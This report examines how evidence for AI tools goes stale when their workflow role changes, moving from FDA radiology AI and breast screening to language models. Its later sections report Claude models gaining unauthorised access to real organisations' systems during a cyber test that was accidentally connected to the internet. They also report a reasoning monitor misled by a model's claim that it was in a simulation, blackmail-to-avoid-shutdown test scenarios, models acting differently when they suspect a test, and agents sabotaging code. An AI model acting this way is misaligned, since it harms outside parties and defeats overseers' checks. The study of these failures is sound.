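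These requirements fit the roles fairly well. A detection aid affects patients only through the clinician, so the maker has to test clinicians using it. A triage tool changes the order of reading, so the maker has to test how well the software picks out urgent scans and whether people then open them sooner. Neither set of requirements requires the maker to measure how many patients would go undiagnosed if nobody read the scans the software didn't flag.

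Position also matters within a category. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing detection aids, lists factors that a study design should consider, including the timing of the marks (during the reading or after it), their number, and the user's knowledge of what the software looks for. The FDA allows trials in real clinics but accepts that they may be impractical for rare diseases. It also warns that a laboratory can't easily reproduce clinical conditions. A maker could therefore follow the guidance and still have only laboratory evidence for one reading order.

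### Why waiting time needs its own test

Triage software can help a patient by getting a scan read sooner, even if it doesn't change the radiologist's conclusion. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) model this benefit with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They measure the time from when a scan enters the reading queue until a clinician first opens it. All of them work at the FDA, and they report that the agency has cleared more than 87 triage devices.

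In the simplest case, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, all types of scan take the same time on average, and the radiologist finishes the current scan before moving to a flagged one. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the share of time the radiologist is busy, and f the share of scans the software flags. The general formulas for a queue with priorities then reduce to:

Wait without software = ρS / (1 − ρ)

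Wait if flagged = ρS / (1 − fρ)

Wait if unflagged = ρS / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

Suppose a reading takes 30 minutes on average and the radiologist is busy 80 percent of the time.

| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| No software | | 120 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 30% | 32 minutes | 158 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 200 minutes |

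The average wait over all patients is 120 minutes in every row. The software doesn't make the radiologist any faster, so the time flagged patients save is added to other patients' waits. This can still be an excellent trade. When 10 percent of scans are flagged, each flagged patient waits 94 minutes less and each unflagged patient waits about 10 minutes more.

The loss falls partly on patients who have the disease the software is meant to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 92 percent among 12 FDA-cleared tools for large vessel occlusion, the artery blockage behind many strokes. At that sensitivity, in the 10 percent row, 92 of every 100 patients with a blockage would wait 26 minutes and the other 8 would wait 130. A radiologist would eventually read all 100 scans and might diagnose every blockage, in which case a study of diagnostic accuracy would find no difference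 with or without the software.

The same software may save almost no time in a quiet department. If the radiologist is busy only 20 percent of the time, the average wait without software is 7.5 minutes, and a flag shortens it by less than a minute and a half. Sensitivity and specificity alone aren't enough for a maker to calculate the time saved.

Patients with other urgent conditions can also wait longer. In one simulated department, a tool checked scans for large vessel occlusions, but none checked for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. Patients with these blockages saved the most time when the tool's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged about 20 percent of scans without one. At that threshold, patients with a subdural bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than they would have without the tool. At looser thresholds, more false alarms moved ahead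 of them in the queue, and the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

Adding a second tool for subdural bleeds helped patients with those bleeds and did little harm to patients with blockages. But when the simulation included subarachnoid haemorrhage, a different kind of bleed that neither tool was meant to detect, patients with it faced significant delays. They did better when the subdural tool was less specific, because it then flagged some of their scans by mistake.

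These results come from theory and simulation. The researchers had no clinical data from a department that used several triage tools, although an earlier, single-tool version of their model had matched real data. They also assumed that the software does not change how long a reading takes. But the basic trade-off doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it exposes a weakness in the triage rules. The regulation's example of effective triage is faster review of *prioritised* images, which a maker could demonstrate without measuring the delay to other patients. Mastrianni and colleagues argue that a full assessment should include patients outside the tool's target group.

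### No American category for rule-out

None of the four categories covers software that clears scans without a human reading them. A maker would struggle to use the 510(k) route for such a tool because there would be no equivalent device to compare it with. The maker would probably have to file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category, or seek premarket approval, which is more demanding. As of early December 2026, no radiology tool appears to have received US authorisation for rule-out.

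The FDA has not set testing rules for this rule-out role, but its existing rules suggest where a maker would have to start. The maker would need to measure the software's standalone accuracy at the actual rule-out threshold, in patients like those it will clear. A reader study would be much less useful, since no clinician reads the cleared scans. The maker would also have to compare the software with radiologists on the same scans, follow up the cleared patients, and count important findings that the software wasn't built to detect. Finally, it would need a plan for checking cleared scans after launch.

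Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the two main American radiology organisations asked the FDA not to develop a pathway yet for algorithms that identify normal examinations or rule out critical disease. They argued that no research-based criteria existed for ensuring that such algorithms would work across different hospitals.

European certification has moved faster. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), Vara obtained a certificate in September 2026 that lets its software report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. PRAIM used Vara's software but could only simulate this use because radiologists still read every scan. The certificate allows Vara to sell the software for rule-out, but each screening programme must still decide whether the evidence justifies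 that use.

### Harrison.ai's request to skip repeat reviews

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which sells AI for X-rays and CT scans, petitioned the FDA to accept a maker's track record in place of some product reviews (Federal Register, 2025). Under the proposal, a company that already had a 510(k) clearance could launch further products in the four categories without a new clearance. It would still have to meet all the existing testing rules, but the FDA would not check the test results before the product went on sale. The company would also take on extra duties to monitor its products, disclose information and train users.

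Under the petition, a triage clearance would count only towards future triage products, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. But a clearance for detection, diagnosis or both would count towards products in any of those three categories, because Harrison.ai considered their testing rules "largely aligned". A company with clearance for software that marks suspicious areas could then have launched software that scores how likely a lesion is to be cancer, without FDA review of the second product.

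Harrison.ai based its case on access. Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, said the delays and costs of repeated reviews were keeping American patients from tools already available elsewhere. It estimated that the proposal would affect product types behind about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices. The company later added that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It also wants to sell software that evaluates more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray at once, but its nine US clearances cover only 13 indications in total. If each group of findings needs its own review, a comprehensive tool will take a long time to reach the US market.

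RSNA (2026) accepted that the current system has problems but opposed the exemption. Its main worry was that imaging AI can miss a finding or wrongly delay a scan without anyone noticing, whereas a broken scanner usually attracts attention. RSNA also argued that performance depends on the workflow as well as on the patients and images, and that each new intended use can fail in its own way. If so, one good product is weak evidence that a company's next one will be good.

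The American College of Radiology (2026) doubted that one clearance proves a company's competence across different body parts and types of scan. If the FDA did grant the exemption, the College wanted public summaries of each product's performance and mandatory participation in an independent national registry. It also noted that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for checking AI tools. Large hospitals might take on the work that the FDA stopped doing, but small practices would mostly have to rely on the maker's claims.

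### The refusal and the company's reply

By law, such a petition is treated as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency denied the petition on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed the petition, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

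One reason for the refusal was that methods that work well for one tool may not suit another. A new indication can require different clinical expertise, different data and a different way of establishing who has the disease. The FDA also rejected the idea that detection and diagnosis tools are interchangeable. A detection tool has to find suspicious areas on the image, while a diagnostic tool scores an area the user has already picked out, so a test of detection doesn't measure diagnosis.

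The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) submission under one product code on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies that made these submissions already had clearance for similar software. The FDA did not identify the product code in the passage Carey describes, so this pattern may not be typical of all imaging AI, but it suggests that past clearance is a poor guarantee of adequate testing.

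The other main reason concerned one of the FDA's criteria for an exemption, which is whether users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before they cause injury. The petition said that radiologists could, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often doesn't know the right answer when the software gives its output. If the software flags an area on a mammogram, a biopsy may be the only way to tell whether the flag was correct. A missed cancer is even harder to notice, because no biopsy follows.

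The FDA also criticised the petition for letting makers judge their own risks and design their own monitoring, without a way for the agency to evaluate each plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond its legal power. The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, under which it approves a set of future updates in advance and the maker can introduce them without a new submission each time.

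Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that these plans would not solve its main problem, the cost and type of evidence the FDA demands. It drew the opposite lesson from the submissions put on hold, arguing that the requirements may need another look if every application runs into trouble, including those from experienced makers. The figure alone can't settle this, since either poor testing or unreasonable standards could produce it.

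The company favours a proposal from the public comments to replace reader studies with standalone studies as the main evidence. It argues that reader studies are expensive and often unlike real practice, and that clinicians routinely verify AI output. The American College of Radiology had made the related suggestion that reader studies may matter less if only doctors qualified to interpret the images themselves can use the tool.

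Their criticism of reader studies has some merit, but qualified readers do not always correct the software. Taib and colleagues found that NHS readers detected fewer of the cancers the software missed when they used it than when they read unaided. A standalone test would have recorded the software's misses but not this drop in the readers' detection, which the maker of a reading aid needs to measure.

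### The UK committee's focus on the whole pathway

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated use. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS on whether a change to a screening programme would do more good than harm, so it looks at what happens to the people screened as well as at the software.

In 2021, a review for the committee by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no prospective study of AI's accuracy in actual breast screening. In the large retrospective studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The review also found it unclear where in the pathway AI would help most. The trials and newer software described above have made much of that evidence out of date, but the committee's reasons for wanting pathway studies still apply.

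Taylor-Phillips and other advisers explained those reasons in 2022. They needed evidence of more than sensitivity, because a tool that finds more cancers may be finding dangerous ones earlier or harmless ones that lead to unnecessary treatment. They wanted to know which types of cancer the AI finds and what happens to interval cancers. They distrusted most retrospective studies because follow-up was uneven, and laboratory reader studies because radiologists perform differently when no patient depends on the result. The committee therefore needed prospective studies that test AI within the screening pathway, where staff respond to it, and that record women's outcomes.

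This standard is much stricter than the American one for a detection aid, which a maker can often meet with a laboratory reader study, and it takes far longer to meet. British screens are three years apart, so a full count of interval cancers could arrive after the maker has replaced the software. The GEMINI study and the London arbitration study are closer to what the committee wants than a standalone test, although GEMINI's interval cancer results are still to come and the decisions in the London study affected no patients.

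The committee did not recommend AI for routine use in breast screening as of February 2025, when the government announced EDITH, a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women. A maker may therefore be allowed to sell its software in Britain long before the national programme adopts it. The programme's choice matters more for screening because the programme decides how many people must read each scan.

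### What authorisation leaves to clinicians

No equivalent of that committee decides how American hospitals read most scans. US device law limits what a maker may claim about its product, but generally leaves doctors free to use it off label. The maker of a triage tool would need a new authorisation to advertise it for rule-out. If a hospital began treating unflagged scans as normal, the main restraints would be professional standards, hospital policy and the threat of a lawsuit. Mammography is more tightly controlled, because federal quality rules require a qualified physician to interpret the images.

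This freedom is justified because a doctor may know of sound new evidence before a company applies to change its label, and because some patients have conditions that no label covers. But unlike a judgment about one patient, a decision to stop reading a whole class of scans can affect thousands of people without a doctor considering any of their individual cases.

Vague labels make the boundary harder to see. The American College of Radiology complained that some intended-use statements don't separate the doctors who should act on a result from other staff who only see it. It warned that this can lead to uses beyond what the FDA would consider the "practice of medicine" and can change the device's risk. The stroke software on treatment teams' phones, which prompted the FDA's 2022 letter, fits that description. The hospitals that are free to move a tool are often the ones the College described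 as lacking the staff and money to test it.

### Language models and draft reports

Whether the FDA regulates a language model as a medical device also depends on what the model analyses. The agency's guidance on clinical decision support, updated in January 2026, sets four criteria for software that it does not regulate as a device. One is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A model that interprets a scan would therefore need device review, but one that suggests follow-up from a radiologist's written report might not if it meets the other three criteria.

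Companies are already developing the second kind. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but does not authorise the company to sell the device.

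A radiologist checking a draft report has a different job from one checking a set of marks, because they have to notice what the text leaves out. In the breast-screening experiment where people checked an earlier reading, they were worse at noticing omissions than at removing false alarms. A test of report-drafting software should therefore include drafts that omit an important finding, and measure how often radiologists catch the omission before they sign.

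## General-purpose AI models whose role changes after release

A maker of imaging software has to state what its product is for before selling it, but a general-purpose language model has no comparably narrow purpose. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text or code in reply to almost any request, so the same model can answer a patient's question or carry out a long programming task. A model's position in the workflow depends on how people set it up, and they can usually change the setup without asking a regulator or running a new test.

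### Who can still catch a language model's error

The workflow positions described for imaging AI apply fairly well to language models. As in mammography, the main question is who looks at the output before it has an effect.

| What the model does | Who can still catch an error | Closest imaging position |
|---|---|---|
| Checks work that a person has finished | The person has already done the work, so a miss leaves it no worse | Second reader |
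| Answers a person's question | The person who asked | Concurrent aid |
| Drafts work that someone reviews | The reviewer, before anyone uses the draft | First reading by AI, followed by a human reading |
| Acts on its own with occasional checks | Whoever does the checks, often after the action has taken effect | Rule-out, for the unchecked steps |
| Screens other output so that people see only part of it | Nobody, for the items it passes | Rule-out |

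Two of these matches are loose. A radiologist with a concurrent aid can also see the scan, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a headache is dangerous may have no independent way to judge the answer, so that role gives less protection than its imaging counterpart. The other is the model that acts on its own, usually called an agent. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. It can delete records within seconds, and anyone who checks later can only establish what happened.

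In code review, evidence about a model in one role could easily be mistaken for evidence about another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that automated review would have caught about a third of past bugs at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. If human reviewers had already missed those bugs, this is a good result for a second reader. But if the company then let the model decide which code changes people read, reviewers would catch only bugs in the changes it selected. The one-third figure doesn't show how many of the bugs people normally catch would be in those changes.

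### How quickly the roles change

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers a September post in which Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but rating errors seem unlikely to explain the whole rise.

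The change is further along in programming. The Next Web reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, while The Decoder reports over 90 percent and says human review has become the bottleneck. That bottleneck gives the company a reason to check less, or to let a model do more of the checking. Either would move Claude to a position in the workflow where people review less of its output.

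These figures come from one company whose staff know the model unusually well, but Anthropic's customers have also changed how they use it. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The time the agent spent working autonomously on a task nearly doubled in three months. Experienced users gave it more autonomy but also monitored it actively, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight.

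One model can also hold several positions at once. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, meaning the customer handed over the task instead of working through it with the model. Anthropic suggested two reasons for the growth of automation across its users: Claude had become better at getting things right the first time, and people had become more confident in it. Both are understandable reasons to delegate, but neither is a test of how the model performs when nobody works alongside it.

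Anthropic (2026) found that by November 2025 use of Claude had shifted back towards people working with it, perhaps because the product had changed. Redesigning a feature can apparently change a model's role for many users at once, even if none of them chose the new role.

### Medical advice from models alone and with people

The best evidence on what happens when a language model changes position in the workflow comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on their own and then with members of the public using them.

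Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in up to two scenarios each, and randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses.

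| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. No group using a model named a relevant condition in more than 34.5 percent of cases or chose the right course of action in more than 44.2 percent. People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

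Much of the loss happened during the conversation. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when they received the whole scenario, but in only 69 percent when a participant described the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

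Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Readers in the mammography experiments sometimes followed the software when it was wrong, but the more common problem here was that people failed to obtain or recognise a correct answer.

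The ranking of the models changed too. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions by itself and Command R+ the worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences in conversation could be due to chance. Even so, a hospital that chose the model with the highest standalone score would have had no good reason to expect it to perform best with patients.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the problem. They scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. The researchers then ran 300 simulated conversations in which a language model played the patient. The simulated patients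 named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time, well above the rates for real participants. The simulations also gave little or no indication of which scenarios real people would find hard. The simulated arbitrators in breast screening had a similar weakness, because a model's output is much easier to simulate than a person's response to it.

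The study is limited because its participants weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or panic. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models date from 2024, and today's much stronger models might ask for the missing symptoms and explain their advice more clearly, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The reason for testing with real users still applies, because the high standalone scores of 2024 did not predict these results.

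Medical training doesn't reliably close the gap. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh's team in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions, before and after seeing a model's answer. The model's answers improved their accuracy but also led to automation bias. Whether a model's help improves decisions evidently depends on the users and the task, which is a good reason to measure it directly.

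### Voting questions and the version of a product

A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline usually doesn't know the answer, so a wrong date may go unnoticed until it is too late. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, two groups tested how often this could happen.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on research for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put common Google searches to seven AI services and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions was inaccurate or outdated, compared with one in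 four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Error rates like these apply to a particular version of a product. A company can build a model into its own software through a developer interface, which may lack features the maker adds to its public chatbot. A low error rate in a public chatbot with web search and election safeguards would be weak evidence about the same model in another company's app that lacked both.

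A second test suggests that the problem isn't just a result of one study's methods. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29 percent of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12 percent could meaningfully mislead users and affect their ability to vote. In two responses, Meta's Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. The 12 percent can't be compared directly with the nonprofit's 5.9 percent, because the two groups used different questions and definitions.

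Results for one group of users may not apply to another. The nonprofit asked some of its voting questions in both Spanish and English. The services refused to answer, returned an error or gave no response for 32 percent of the Spanish questions and 14 percent of the English ones. An average based mostly on English answers would hide this difference.

### A simulation that was connected to the internet

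In a more serious example, the setting of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests changed by accident. Before releasing a model, the company measures the model's ability to attack computer systems by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is reasonable in a sealed environment because an attack can't damage anything real.

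According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet in four incidents, although the instructions had described a simulation without internet access. Over seven test runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had the same task as before, and nobody had decided to give them a new role, but their actions now affected people outside the test.

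Anthropic initially attributed the incidents mostly to operational mistakes, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. After investigating more closely, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

The models responded differently to the change of setting. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, continued despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often in reruns with added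 clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a test with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. An efficient study of an AI tool as a second reader has a similar gap, because it leaves out the patients who would be at risk if the tool were used for rule-out. More tests of the same design would not have filled either gap.

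The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, also without its usual safeguards, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic later recreated the main situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Their rate of harmful action could therefore be much higher or lower on a system they believed was real.

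### What the monitors and searches missed

Anthropic also used the incidents to test models in a screening role, running several automated monitors on the records to see whether they would have caught the behaviour. New monitors, which can block actions in real time, caught it reliably. Another set reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

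This resembles conditional dependence in imaging, where the human and the software miss the same cancers. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of events may fail in the same cases as the model, and then it adds little as a second check. One missed incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but the missed incident was the most serious one. Such a monitor can still be worth having as an extra check, like a second reader, because the other safeguards still apply when it misses something. But it would be a poor choice for deciding which of an agent's actions get no other review.

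Anthropic's search for further incidents is the closest match to rule-out. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review, so about 98 percent got no further check. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

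This is reassuring, but four known cases are a very small test set. By the formula used earlier for rare cancers, (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, a search that finds four out of four could still be missing up to 53 percent of such incidents. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the second search's designers already knew about all four. To measure its misses, they would need people to read a random sample of the records it did not flag, or they could plant realistic test cases in the records before running the search.

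### Does good behaviour carry over to new roles?

Developers would worry less about a change of role if they could train a model to behave well in every role. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. For their main test, they placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

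Researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in scenarios where the model itself faced the dilemma and had to act. The training still cut its misbehaviour on that test to about zero, so what it had learned as an adviser carried over to its conduct as an agent. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although the material was unrelated to the test scenarios.

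Training on cases that resembled the test was less useful because it improved scores on the test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that showing the model good responses to such cases lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, while responses that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to 3 percent. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of ethical advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

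This is encouraging evidence that behaviour can transfer between roles, but new tests are still needed. The researchers measured the effect in fictional scenarios and audits, where no real person could be harmed. The finding is also a reason to distrust some high scores, because if a developer has trained a model on cases like those in a test, its score may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

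*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures by leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These are case studies, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

### Which imaging mechanisms apply

The mechanisms from imaging have very different amounts of support when applied to language models.

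| Mechanism in imaging | Support for language models |
|---|---|
| Results alone don't predict results with people | Direct evidence from Bean and colleagues |
| People follow wrong output | Direct evidence from physicians, but none here from people who supervise agents |
| Removing a person loses the errors that only the person caught | Follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies measured it |
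| The checker and the thing it checks fail on the same cases | One incident, in which a model's reasoning misled a monitor |
| Rare misses need very large samples | Follows from the statistics, with only four known incidents to test a search |
| A new position needs a new threshold | Applies to monitors that return a score, but not to open-ended answers |
| Readers behave differently when problems become rarer | No direct evidence here |

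The loss in the third row deserves the most attention. To measure it, researchers would need to record which errors the person caught and which the model caught in the same pieces of work. Companies that use both human and automated code review could collect this data fairly easily while people still read every change, but it becomes much harder once people stop doing so.

The last row may matter a great deal as models improve. An engineer who finds a serious mistake in one of every ten pieces of AI-written code has good reason to keep looking. If only one piece in a thousand has a serious mistake, the engineer may start to skim, as radiologists may do when cancer is rare. This is plausible, but the studies above didn't test it.

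### Open-ended tasks, updates and models that recognise a test

An imaging tool has one task and a limited set of possible errors. It either flags a cancer or misses it, so researchers can calculate its sensitivity. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no list could cover everything that might go wrong in that time. People can test only for failures they have thought of. The comparison with imaging is therefore strongest where a language model has a narrow job, such as choosing between five levels of medical care, and weakest for an agent with broad permissions.

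Frequent updates also make test results go out of date sooner. Kulp (2025) reports that MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily from July to November 2024 and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. In Anthropic's recreated cybersecurity test, the rate of severe harm fell from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5 to roughly 30 percent with Mythos 5.1, so the result for one version was a poor guide to the next on the same task. Imaging software changes too, but a hospital can recalibrate a threshold when scores drift, whereas an open-ended model has no single threshold to adjust.

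The biggest difference from imaging software, which returns the same score for the same image in a trial and in a clinic, is that a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Its instructions and surroundings can contain clues about whether anything real is at stake. For example, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

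A model's belief that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. The model will look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use if it behaves recklessly because it thinks everything is a simulation, and safer if it behaves well because it suspects an evaluation. If testers can't tell which is happening, a larger sample will estimate the model's behavior in tests more precisely but may not improve the estimate for its new role.

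## Designing evaluations for a role that can change

Schools faced this problem long before AI companies did. A school district may use one mathematics test to place pupils in courses, decide who moves up a year and judge teachers. Evidence that the test is good for placing pupils doesn't show that it is a fair way to judge teachers. Testing specialists therefore assess validity separately for each proposed use of a score, and avoid calling a test "valid" without specifying the use.

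### Validity belongs to a use

The standard definition of validity comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidelines from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME). Shepard (2016) explains that this definition treats the interpretation of a score and its use as one idea. Under the guidelines, anyone who wants to use a test in a way its developer has not supported is responsible for providing the evidence. A hospital that moved an AI tool from second reader to rule-out would therefore need to supply evidence for the new use.

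Earlier specialists divided validity into separate types. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected that this left out the social consequences of using scores. Critics of Messick's combined definition reply that it confuses what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. That distinction fits the drift in Google's mammography software, whose scores kept much the same meaning after its old thresholds were no longer suitable. On either view, a clinic needs evidence about the new use.

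In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI. A system's ability to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Salaudeen and colleagues also argue against discarding a result because it can't support the broadest claim, since it may well support a narrower one.

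Before using an evaluation to justify a new role, evaluators should check whether the claim is about the same property that the evaluation measured, and whether the argument depends on an abstract ability that nobody can measure directly. Suppose a coding model's suggestions pass automated tests 95 percent of the time, and a manager concludes that it can safely approve other people's code. The test results don't show whether the model can spot harm in code that somebody else wrote. The manager is relying on an unmeasured belief that the model "understands code", when the company could directly measure how often it approves harmful code.

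*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses separate notation for the model, the evaluation data, the metric and the decision based on the scores. A new role can change only the decision. Repeating the old benchmark would then give the same score whether or not the model suits the new role.

AI developers have been slow to adopt this way of thinking, and some tests work poorly even for their original purpose. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks, checking whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability and differ from measures of other abilities. It reports substantial problems in individual benchmarks and asks developers to document what each one is supposed to cover. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), AI evaluators have paid little attention to whether their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026),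 a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, concludes that results depend on context and remain provisional. The review left out agents because methods for testing them are still new, although agents are the systems whose roles are easiest to expand.

### A procedure for re-evaluation

Combining these ideas with the methods of the better imaging studies gives a procedure with six steps:

1. State the role that the old tests covered, including the model's tools and permissions and who reviewed its output.
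2. List what would make it a new role.
3. Mark which old results still apply.
4. Run the model unseen beside the existing process.
5. Move in stages, with limits set in advance.
6. Keep auditing a random sample of what the model clears.

Suppose a software company has used a model to suggest code for a year, with an engineer reading every line before it goes into the product. The company now wants the model to approve low-risk changes on its own, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The company makes 10,000 changes a month, and the model would approve about 6,000 of them.

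The statement of the old role can briefly say that the model wrote code in two programming languages, could read the project's files but not alter the shared code, and had an engineer who read everything it wrote. The new role removes almost everything that protected the company, because the model now judges code instead of writing it, needs permission to alter the shared code, and approves code that nobody else reads.

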